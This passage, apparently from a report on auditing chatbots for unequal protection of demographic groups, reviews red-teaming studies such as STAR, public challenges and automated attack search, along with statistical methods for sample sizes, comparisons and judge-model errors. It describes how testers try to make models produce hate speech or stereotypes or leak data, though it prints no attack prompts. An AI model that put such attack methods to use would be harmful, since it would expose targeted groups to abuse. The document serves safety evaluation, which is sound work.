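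Testers also draw on their own experience. In the earlier projects that Weidinger and colleagues cite, most red teamers were white, heterosexual and not disabled, and men often outnumbered women. Most red teaming was also in English. Such a team could easily not think to test for a caste insult in Hindi, or fail to recognize one in a model's answer.

The format of the tests can also leave gaps. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a 2026 interview study, found that practitioners often neglected the context in which people would use a system. Only three interviewees had developed methods for multi-turn conversations, so many teams may miss abuse that builds up gradually.

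### Assigning targets at random

STAR, a method from Google DeepMind, takes most of these choices away from the tester. Each test has four steps:

1. Software fills in a template with random values. They tell the tester which safety rule to try to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also name a target group.
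2. The tester chooses a topic and holds a written conversation with the model, averaging about 16 turns.
3. Two annotators rate on a four-point scale whether the model broke the rule, and explain their ratings. If the attack targeted a group, both annotators normally belong to it.
4. If the ratings are two or more points apart, a third person reads both explanations and adds a rating. The researchers keep all three.

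In January 2024, 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations with one proprietary model. The target groups were four races, three genders and eight combinations of the two, such as Black women.

Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with a 2022 Anthropic project and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference to see whether the instructions changed what people tested. They used a text embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Software then grouped a sample of the conversations into 20 clusters, and reviewers named the topics. Three concerned racism, demographic hate, or racial and gender bias.

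| Project | Conversations sampled | In the three hate and bias clusters | In the project's three largest clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3,767 | 15% | 52% |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | 7% | 43% |
| STAR | 3,976 | 51% | 56% |

STAR's conversations were about as concentrated as Anthropic's, but on the subjects the researchers had chosen. Anthropic's testers focused on malicious acts, crime and creative writing, much of it sexual. The DEF CON contestants often tried to get passwords and personal data. The projects had different models and aims, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference.

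STAR found no significant difference in the model's failures between races or between genders taken separately. Combinations of race and gender did matter, for both hate speech (p = 0.004) and stereotypes (p = 0.016). The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about White men, though not for every group of non-White women. Testing race and gender only separately would have missed these differences. Khorramrouz and Levy found that combining identities usually didn't reduce people's protection, but STAR suggests that auditors can't rely on that.

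### Who should attack and who should judge

Annotators from the target group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which fits better with the roughly 41% they show for each rule separately.) Most of the difference was in hate speech, where the rates were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

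Group members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to pass an answer because it had a disclaimer. Annotators often disagreed, for example about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes promotes them. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arbitrators usually weighed both explanations rather than simply siding with one.

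In STAR, testers who belonged to the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, which is not a clear difference (p = 0.30). A diverse team may still help in open-ended testing, mainly by thinking of groups that others would forget. STAR couldn't test this because its instructions told everyone which group to target. The success rates also don't measure whether group members found different kinds of failure.

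Matching also limits which groups a team can test. STAR's organizers could not recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so these groups received fewer attacks than planned. All 313 participants lived in the United States, and only about four said they were Muslim, five Jewish and three aged 65 or over. This pool could hardly have supplied enough matched annotators for a large test of abuse aimed at Muslims, Jews or older people.

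STAR did not assign attacks by religion, age, disability or sexual orientation, and it tested only in English. Its templates could include other groups, but Weidinger and colleagues combined at most two traits because longer instructions would be harder for testers to follow.

### How much the instructions matter

A red team's written instructions can change what it finds, even when the testers and the model stay the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some gave testers a single sentence of instructions, others gave several hundred words, and some never defined what counted as harmful.

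They then ran an experiment with AI agents in place of human testers. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each set and sent them to five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The success rate is the share of attacks that a judge model labeled successful.

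| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, one specific harm 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Examples made the largest difference, but this evidence is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. The use of examples varied only between the five original exercises, not within them, so another difference between the exercises could explain the result. The same is true of definitions. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the level of detail, which makes that result more reliable, but the effect was small. The higher rate for one specific harm came entirely from psychological harm.

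In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm sought therefore affected success nearly as much as the target model did.

The experiment did not vary the target group, and human testers may respond to instructions differently. Still, a report of few failures for one group is hard to interpret without the testers' instructions, which may have directed them elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists instructions and team composition among the factors that affect which risks a red team covers.

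### Opening the test to the public

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that companies' own red teams are often too uniform and rely too much on the developer's categories of harm. They describe three public exercises from late 2024, all involving Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit where some of these researchers work.

One exercise, run with the US standards agency NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Their tasks were to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers, so despite the wide recruitment, the exercise did not test how well models protect different groups. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for a second exercise, on office software.

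The third exercise did focus on groups. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, reports in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) that 54 experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries met to test four models for cultural bias, and that more than 300 people joined online. Participants wrote ordinary requests rather than attacks, in English and regional languages.

Testers earned bonus points for finding failures in at least four of five categories. At the in-person event, they flagged 570 responses for gender bias, 510 for geography or national identity, 505 for race, religion or ethnicity, 426 for social class and 198 in an open category. The spread is fairly even, but we can't tell whether the bonus caused it without a similar event that didn't offer one.

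Local experts added concerns that a standard American list would probably omit, such as caste in India and bias against young people in Vietnam. But a vote on priorities can easily leave out a small or unpopular group. Each country voted for its three main concerns, and none chose disability or sexual orientation, although Indonesian participants described prejudice against LGBT people.

Annotators confirmed 49.2% of the responses that testers flagged in English and 67.2% of those flagged in regional languages. IMDA suggests that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that the results are only indicative. Because the percentages exclude responses that testers did not flag, they measure how often annotators agreed with testers rather than how often the models failed.

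The next challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had more than 80 participants from 14 countries. It tested for data leaks rather than bias, so it can't show whether the biases found in 2024 have diminished.

### Searching with software

Automated red teaming can run many more tests. A simple version builds a grid with types of harm on one side and styles of request on the other. One language model writes a request for each square, and another judges the tested model's response.

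The grid grows quickly with each new feature. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight features with five values each give more than 390,000 combinations, which would take over 20 days to test at five seconds each. Their program starts with random combinations, then repeatedly recombines and alters those that came closest to causing a failure. Across tests of chatbot safety and in-car assistants, it found 2.5 times as many failures on average as earlier methods.

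A program can find more failures without testing more groups. The safety test had 5,600 possible combinations, and a run of about 1,000 tests could reach at most 18% of them. A program scored on the failures it finds may also keep returning to a known weakness, as human testers do. If a model protects disabled people poorly, the program could use all its tests on that weakness and never check how well the model protects Sikhs.

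Weidinger and colleagues mention quality-diversity search as one remedy. It keeps the most successful request for each square, so a strong result in one square can't displace the results in the others.

Auditors who adapt such programs should also check how the programs handle near-duplicate tests. Sorokin and colleagues' program discards a test if its text is too similar to another's. In an audit of demographic groups, that rule could delete one of the two prompts in a counterfactual swap, because they differ only in the group they name.

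### Three ways to measure a test's coverage

The most direct measure of coverage is the share of planned cells that contain at least one test. It makes a missing group easy to spot if the group is on the list. But it counts a cell with one weak request the same as a cell with 100 good ones.

Some researchers use "coverage" differently. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) measures how widely a red team finds failures across policy categories and languages, so a high score may reflect thorough testing or an unsafe model. Auditors should report the cells they tested separately from those where they found failures.

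Red teams can also measure how widely their tests spread across a text-embedding map. This can reveal repetition that the cell count misses, such as 50 versions of the same story. However, two requests that differ only in the group's name will usually lie close together, so the map can look full even when a group is missing.

*RACC* (2026) instead uses the model's internal activations to check whether tests reach different clusters of safety-related concepts, pairs of concepts and the areas between clusters. This requires access to the model's internals. The clusters come from an initial set of examples, so a group missing from those examples may not have a cluster of its own.

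Auditors can also track how often new kinds of failure still appear. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives

chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. If 1,000 tests have revealed 12 kinds of failure once each, the chance is about 1.2%. This helps a team decide when to stop, but only for the kind of testing it has been doing. A team that never writes in Khmer may see the estimate fall almost to zero without finding a single failure in Khmer.

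### Testing every pair instead of every cell

Suppose an auditor wants to test 41 target groups, 20 policy rules, 10 languages and 5 types of request. The number of cells is

41 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 41,000

Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, requires only that every pair of values appear in at least one test. Each group must appear with each rule, each rule with each language, and so on. There are 41 × 20 = 820 pairs of group and rule, and each test can include only one such pair, so the auditor needs at least 820 tests.

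In this case, 820 are also enough. Number the groups *g* from 0 to 40 and the rules *r* from 0 to 19, and write one test for each pair. Then choose the language and the type of request by

language = (*g* + *r*) mod 10

type = (2*g* + *r*) mod 5

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Every pair of values now appears at least once, using only 2% of the cells.

STAR's 8,360 conversations took 3,236 hours of paid work, or about 23 minutes each. The table uses that pace to estimate the cost of human testing.

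| Goal | Minimum number of tests | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 820 | About 320 |
| Every combination of three values | 8,200 | About 3,200 |
| Every cell | 41,000 | About 15,900 |

At five seconds per test, software could test every cell once in about 57 hours. People would still have to check that the requests were realistic and the labels correct in ten languages.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that depend on three or more values. Suppose a model fails only when a request breaks the rule against hateful content, targets elderly people and is in Portuguese. Only one of the 820 tests combines that rule with elderly people, and that test could be in any of the ten languages. The tests cover only a tenth of the combinations of group, rule and language.

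Pairwise tests are unsuitable for measuring gaps between groups. Under the same rule, one group's test might be a joke in Hindi and another's an essay in English, so a difference in refusals may come from the language or format rather than the group. Auditors can use pairwise tests to find weak spots, then measure them with counterfactual swaps and more requests per cell.

The method also cannot make up for a poor list of groups. An auditor who used Khorramrouz and Levy's 41 groups could test every pair and still learn nothing about abuse of elderly or disabled people. The list would also need separate entries for combinations such as Black women, where STAR suggests some failures may occur.

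### Why success rates don't show what users experience

A red team's success rate, like an overall refusal rate, depends on the mix of requests, and red teams send a very different mix from ordinary users. Suppose a system fails on 40% of disguised attacks and 0.1% of plain requests. A red team that sends equal numbers of each will report a success rate of about 20%. If only one in 1,000 user requests is a disguised attack, the same system will fail on about 0.14% of requests in ordinary use.

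Real conversations differ from tests. Weidinger and colleagues also sorted 3,165 conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour into the same 20 clusters. Only 6% fell into the three hate and bias clusters, compared with 51% of STAR's. Kaur (2026) found in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks.

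A red team's success rate also depends on how it counts attempts. An expert may send 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, before one succeeds. Kaur counts this as one successful campaign rather than one success in 100 independent tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate that depends on the goals, conditions and definition of success, so two systems' rates are comparable only if these match.

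A campaign that finds nothing can still be informative, depending on the method's record. Kaur's formula for the strength of that evidence can be written as

strength = (1 − *q*<sub>safe</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>unsafe</sub>)

where *q* is the chance that the method would succeed against an acceptably safe or an unsafe model. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it would succeed against 90% and 85%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5.

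A red team may find no failures for a group because of the testers' own limits. A team that knows the common slurs against one community but not the coded insults against another could report that the model is equally safe for both. Kaur recommends first trying a testing method on a model known to have the weakness being tested for. An auditor could do this for each group to check that the team can find such failures when they exist.

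## Choosing prompts, comparisons and sample sizes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's chatbot protects different groups equally well from abuse. Before seeing any results, the auditor has to decide which groups to compare, which prompts to use, and how many. The audit below is invented, but the calculations are standard.

### Choosing the cells

The auditor first lists the policy rules that protect people from abuse, which here cover hateful content, harassment, threats and sexual content about real people. The auditor then lists the groups the policy names and adds others that policies and published tests often omit, such as elderly people, migrants, oppressed castes and people with mental disabilities. People who live where the chatbot is popular can suggest more.

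Combining the four rules with 41 groups, two languages and three types of request gives 984 cells. Sending 155 prompts for each cell would produce about 152,500 responses, far more than people could easily check.

The auditor gives priority to cells where a failure would do serious harm, where the requests are common, or where nobody has tested before. Small communities rarely rank high on frequency, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for cells picked at random from the rest. Pairwise testing is another way to spread that part of the budget.

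Next, the auditor writes down the main comparisons, the smallest gap that would matter and the method of analysis. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testing bodies, calls this preregistration. It advises evaluators to approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start work with the model. The guidance excludes refusal testing, but this advice applies equally well to it.

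Auditors can still run unplanned analyses after preregistering, as long as they label them as unplanned. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main tests for multiple comparisons and reported the others separately as exploratory.

The plan also has to define each rate the same way for every group, as Chouldechova and colleagues require for comparisons between systems. An auditor would break this rule by counting a failure for one group if any of five responses was harmful, but for another group only if the first response was harmful.

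### Matched prompts and when they fail

Matched prompts are counterfactual swaps on a larger scale, made by filling in the same templates for every group. The audit needs one set of harmful templates and one set of harmless templates.

The name used for a group in a prompt could itself affect the result. Khorramrouz and Levy checked this by replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" and found no significant difference, but other changes in wording may have a larger effect.

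Swapping the group named in a prompt can fail as a comparison because a stereotype is specific to one group. A story in which Jews secretly control the banks repeats an old libel, but the same story about Canadians is just strange. Other swaps produce unnatural sentences. Telling people to "go back to their own country" makes sense as an insult to immigrants but not to women. A model may refuse the natural version and misunderstand the unnatural one, which would look like a gap in protection.

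Differences in severity are harder to spot. Saying that a group shouldn't be allowed to drive repeats a sexist cliché if the group is women, takes a side in a public debate if it is people over 90, and states the law if it is blind people. Deliberately rewriting a prompt for each group may not keep severity equal either. When Khorramrouz and Levy had Llama adapt hostile text to a new target, some of the new versions were milder, and the two annotators often disagreed about whether the milder versions counted as successful attacks.

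Before the test, the auditor can have people rate every version of each prompt template for severity and naturalness, without seeing the chatbot's responses. Some raters should belong to the group named, and some should rate the versions for all groups, so that a strict set of raters doesn't make one group's prompts look worse. The auditor can then keep only the templates with similar ratings across groups.

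Templates miss much real abuse, so the auditor should write a second set of prompts for each group, with help from people who know the abuse aimed at that group, and analyze this set separately.

### Testing a gap with matched pairs

Suppose the auditor wants to be able to detect a gap between refusal rates of 80% for group A and 70% for group B. Two conventions determine the sample size. The test should report a gap only 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% significance level), and should detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time (80% power). If each group has its own unrelated prompts, the number needed per group is

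*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the responses vary, and 0.1 is the gap.

With matched prompts, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs in which the chatbot refused one version and not the other. If *D* is the share of such pairs and δ is the gap, the number of pairs needed is

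*n* = [1.96 × √*D* + 0.84 × √(*D* − δ²)]² / δ²

If 20% of pairs disagree, this comes to about 155 pairs, or 310 responses instead of 580. The reduction depends on how well the matching works. If only 10% of pairs disagree, the smallest share possible with a 10-point gap, about 76 pairs are enough. If 38% disagree, as they would if the two responses in a pair were unrelated, the auditor needs nearly 300 pairs, so matching doesn't reduce the number of responses. A small pilot can give a rough value for *D*.

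Suppose the main test then gives these results:

| | B refused | B not refused |
|---|---|---|
| **A refused** | 101 | 23 |
| **A not refused** | 8 | 23 |

The chatbot refused 124 of the 155 requests about group A (80.0%) and 109 of those about group B (70.3%). If it treated the groups alike, the 31 disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's statistic measures how far they depart from that:

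(23 − 8)² / (23 + 8) = 7.26

This gives *p* ≈ 0.007, so a split this uneven would be unlikely if there were no gap.

Separate error bars can hide this result. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 73% to 86% for group A and 63% to 77% for group B. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises declaring a difference only when intervals do not overlap, a rule that would miss this gap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against comparing overlapping error bars by eye and recommends an interval for the difference itself. For matched yes-or-no results, Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which here runs from about 2.5 to 16.6 points, so the gap is probably real but could be trivial or serious.

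Statisticians disagree about how to calculate error bars for small tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula based on the bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it fails with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible rates and update it with the data. In Arawjo's simulations of matched tests with up to 100 items, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case accuracy than the Bayesian method from Bowyer's team. Arawjo and Bowyer's team agree that bootstrap intervals, which resample the results many times, are usually too narrow in small tests.

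Ignoring the matching can also hide gaps. Khorramrouz and Levy used matched templates but analyzed them with a chi-square test, which treats all responses as independent. This usually makes differences harder to detect, so a matched test might have found a significant difference between genders in GPT-4o, though still a small one. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to more than two groups.

### Repeated responses and related prompts

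Because chatbots vary their answers, an auditor might send each of 100 prompts five times and treat the results as 500 observations. But five responses to one prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information than responses to five different prompts. The effective sample size is roughly

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *N* is the total number of responses, *m* the number per prompt and ρ the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With ρ = 0.8, the 500 responses are worth only 500 / 4.2 ≈ 119 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of repeats would never be worth more than 125, so the auditor would learn much more from 500 different prompts.

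Repeating prompts helps more when a chatbot's responses are inconsistent. In one of Miller's examples, the correlation between responses to the same prompt is about one third, and collecting four responses per prompt instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error). In another, collecting ten responses to each of 198 questions reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to less than 8.

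Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary, because this changes the behaviour under test. NAAIMES notes that some variation remains even at a temperature of zero.

Results from different prompts can also be correlated if the prompts share a template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with maths questions. Scores on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each question came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the questions came from ten templates with ten variants each. An auditor who rewords ten hostile requests ten times each could likewise get a less precise refusal rate than one who writes 100 separate requests.

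Versions of a prompt in different languages are also related, so a multilingual audit should treat them as one cluster, a set of related items that the analysis keeps together. When Miller did this for a set of maths questions translated into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Clustered standard errors correct for this but need enough clusters. With only ten templates, Qiu found that resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. Ordinary intervals widened using a correlation estimated from a pilot did better, containing the true score at least 93% of the time. The pilot and the main test should not share templates, so all variants of a template should go in one or the other. In Qiu's first attempt, most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the main test at another difficulty level.

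How much uncertainty to report also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's statistical guidance, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider range of similar questions. Repeating 100 prompts many times could show almost exactly how a chatbot handles those prompts, but it would show much less about how it handles other requests users might make, which is what an audit normally aims to measure.

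### Comparing many groups

Forty-one groups give 41 × 40 / 2 = 820 possible comparisons. If the chatbot treated all the groups identically, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 41 false gaps. There are several ways to deal with this:

| Method | Tests | Threshold for *p* | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, all pairs | 820 | 0.00006 | The chance of even one false gap |
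| Benjamini–Hochberg, all pairs | 820 | Depends on the results | The expected share of reported gaps that are false |
| Each group against the overall mean, with Bonferroni | 41 | 0.0012 | The chance of even one false gap |

The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It is simple, but detecting the 10-point gap would then take about 470 matched pairs instead of 155.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a threshold of 0.05 × *k* / *m*, where *m* is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest *p*-value that is at or below its threshold, and reports that result and all those with smaller *p*-values. With five *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.30, the auditor would report four gaps using this method but only the first using Bonferroni.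 Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for weak spots that the auditor will test again. Bonferroni is better for a short list of serious accusations, where one false result could do real damage.

Comparing each group with the overall mean shows only whether the chatbot protects that group unusually well or badly. The mean depends on which groups are on the list, so if most of them are poorly protected, a poorly protected group will look normal. The auditor should also report each group's actual rate.

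Arawjo recommends less conservative corrections, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the overlap in prompts between many comparisons. The simplest remedy is still to choose few main comparisons. An auditor who names ten comparisons in advance can use a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.00006, and treat the other 810 as exploratory.

### Small and combined groups

The number of combined groups, such as elderly Muslim women, grows quickly as attributes are added, so each group may get only a few prompts. Templates make extra prompts easy to produce, but prompts written for a particular group and labels from its members are often scarce. If the chatbot refuses 10 of 20 harmful requests about one such group, the 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from about 30% to 70%.

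A hierarchical model analyzes all the groups together and uses what it learns from the larger ones to improve estimates for the smaller ones. A simple version is

log-odds of refusal = average + age effect + religion effect + gender effect + combination effect + prompt effect

The log-odds is log[*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of refusal. The combination effect allows the refusal rate for elderly Muslim women, for example, to differ from what their age, religion and gender would predict separately. The model assumes that most such effects are fairly small and estimates their typical size from the data. The prompt effect accounts for some prompts being more likely than others to be refused.

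The resulting estimate lies between the group's own result and the prediction from the other groups:

estimate = *w* × observed + (1 − *w*) × predicted

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here τ is the typical size of a combination effect and *s* is the standard error of the group's own result. Suppose the model predicts a 75% refusal rate for a group with an observed rate of 50%, and τ is 8 points. With 20 prompts, *s* is about 11 points and *w* is 0.34, so the estimate is about 66%. With 200 prompts, *w* rises to 0.84 and the estimate falls to 54%. (This example uses percentages for simplicity, while the full model works in log-odds.)

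Such estimates are, on average, closer to the truth than separate ones. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) reports lower estimation error from analyzing many datasets jointly. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the UK AI Security Institute built for models of this kind. In NIST's tests on 22 language models, a related method gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions.

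If a small group really is an exception, a hierarchical model will pull its estimate towards those of the other groups and make the problem look milder. STAR found failures for combinations of race and gender that did not appear for either trait alone, an effect that such a model could understate when there are few prompts. The auditor should publish the raw counts beside the estimates, and send more prompts about any group whose own result is far from the model's prediction.

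### Showing that two groups are treated alike

A non-significant difference doesn't show that a chatbot treats two groups equally, and a company could get that result just by using too few prompts. Suppose 31 of 155 pairs disagree again, but this time the split is 18 to 13. The gap is 3.2 points, which is not significant on McNemar's test (*p* ≈ 0.37). But the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 10 points, so the chatbot could still refuse requests about group A 10 points more often.

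To support a claim of equal treatment, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor must choose in advance the largest gap that would be unimportant, say 5 points in either direction. The test then considers two hypotheses, that the gap is at least 5 points in group A's favour and that it is at least 5 points in group B's. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the gap is smaller than 5 points. The auditor can conclude the same if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. In this example, the 90% interval is about −3 to 9, so the test does not support a claim of equal treatment.

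Showing equivalence takes more data than many auditors might expect. If there is truly no gap and outcomes differ in 20% of pairs, an audit needs about 685 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a 5-point margin. With a 10-point margin, about 170 pairs are enough, but most people would consider a 10-point gap important.

A Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that the gap is within the margin, as Corani and colleagues do when comparing two classifiers. A reader may find "a 70% chance that the gap is under 5 points" easier to use than a failed test, though the figure depends partly on the model's starting assumptions.

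A result can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With tens of thousands of prompts, a test may detect a gap of half a percentage point. The auditor can report that the gap is real but smaller than the margin.

### When failures are rare

Some failures are so rare that an audit may not find any. The usual error bar is useless in that case. Bowyer and colleagues point out that it shrinks to zero when every result is the same. It would imply that a chatbot with no failures in 20 prompts can never fail.

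A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean result implausible. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

If an auditor finds no failures in 300 prompts, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

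The bound applies only to the mix of prompts tested. If the 300 prompts were split evenly across all 41 groups, each group had about seven, and seven prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35% for that group.

Repeating prompts also weakens the bound. If the 300 responses came from 60 prompts sent five times each, with a correlation of 0.8 between responses to the same prompt, they would provide about as much information as 71 independent responses, and the bound would rise to roughly 4%.

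Gaps are also hard to detect when failures are rare. If the harmful compliance rate is 1% for one group and 2% for another, an auditor needs about 2,300 unrelated prompts per group to detect the difference, even though the second group's risk is twice as high. Harder prompts would produce more failures and might reveal a gap with fewer tests, but the auditor would still need the larger sample to compare the groups' risks from plain requests.

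## Scoring errors and false gaps

An audit with well-chosen prompts and a large sample can still report a gap that does not exist or miss one that does. The judge may make more mistakes about one group than another, or the prompts about one group may include more harmful ones. With dozens of groups, a few will look unusual by chance.

### How a judge can create a gap

Suppose a chatbot produces harmful content for 10% of the harmful requests about group A and 10% of those about group B. A judge model catches 90% of the harmful responses for both groups. But it wrongly flags 2% of the safe responses about group A and 8% of those about group B, perhaps because group B's name often appears in abusive text. The rate that the audit measures is

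measured rate = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the true rate, *s* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. This gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 10.8% for group A and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 16.2% for group B. The audit reports a gap of 5.4 points although the chatbot treats the groups identically, and sending more prompts would only make the wrong figure more precise.

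A judge's errors can also hide a gap. If the judge caught only half of the harmful responses about group B, because much of the abuse is coded, and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, a true harmful-response rate of 18.3% would also be measured as 10.8%. Group B would then look as safe as group A despite having nearly twice the risk.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap is (*s* − *f*) times the true one. Such errors make a real gap look smaller but can't create a false one.

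### Correcting the measured rates

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*t* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For group A this is (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 10%, and for group B it is (16.2 − 8) / (90 − 8) = 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. To estimate *s* and *f*, people label a sample of the responses that the judge has labelled.

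Each group needs its own sample. If the auditor pooled the labels and used the average false-alarm rate of 5% for both groups, the corrected rates would be 6.8% and 13.2%. The false gap would grow from 5.4 to 6.4 points, because dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies any error left by the pooled rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example, though it compares two language models rather than two demographic groups. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a shared sample widened this false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

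On maths questions, the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models. The shared correction still turned a near-tie into an apparent gap of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Finding no significant difference in a judge's accuracy is therefore not enough to justify a shared sample.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose that, for each group in the first example, the judge alone labels 1,000 responses, and both the judge and people label another 250 chosen at random. The table compares three ways to estimate the gap.

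| Method | 95% margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.3 points |
| Correction formula | ±5.9 points |
| Human and judge labels combined (PPI++) | ±3.8 points |

Here the correction formula does slightly worse than ignoring the judge altogether. The third method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the 1,000 − judge's rate in the sample)

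The weight λ is smaller when the judge is less reliable. Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable method overall, though its estimate of Gemma's lead in biology, about 14 points, was too high. PPI++ needs a sample that represents the responses in the audit. The correction formula still works if the sample has a different share of harmful responses than the audit, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

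### How accurate judges are in practice

Judges are usually much better at recognizing refusals than harmful compliance. Khorramrouz and Levy removed the obvious refusals with a keyword search, then had each model classify its own remaining responses. Compared with human labels for 500 responses, the results had an F1 score of 98.4% for refusals but only 53.5% for compliance. (Their table gives 52.1% and 58.5% for compliance, one figure for each annotator.)

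Only 3.8% of the 500 responses were compliant, about 19 in all, so the compliance score is uncertain. If the sample were spread evenly over the 41 groups, each group would have about 12 responses and, on average, fewer than one compliant response, which is far too few to show whether the errors varied by group. The findings about refusal rates are therefore more reliable than those about compliance rates.

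Brito and colleagues scored responses by a majority vote of three judge models. The vote agreed with people on 91.3% of English responses and 89.6% of Portuguese ones. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.81 in English and 0.73 in Portuguese. The lower accuracy in Portuguese explains little of why MiJaBench's gaps are smaller in that language. If the judges' errors were similar for every group, the drop in accuracy would shrink a 17-point gap by only a point or two.

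People labelled 96 responses for each group in each language, but the paper does not report the judges' errors by group. Such errors are unlikely to explain a 42-point gap, but they could account for a difference of a point or two, such as the one between women and Native Americans in English.

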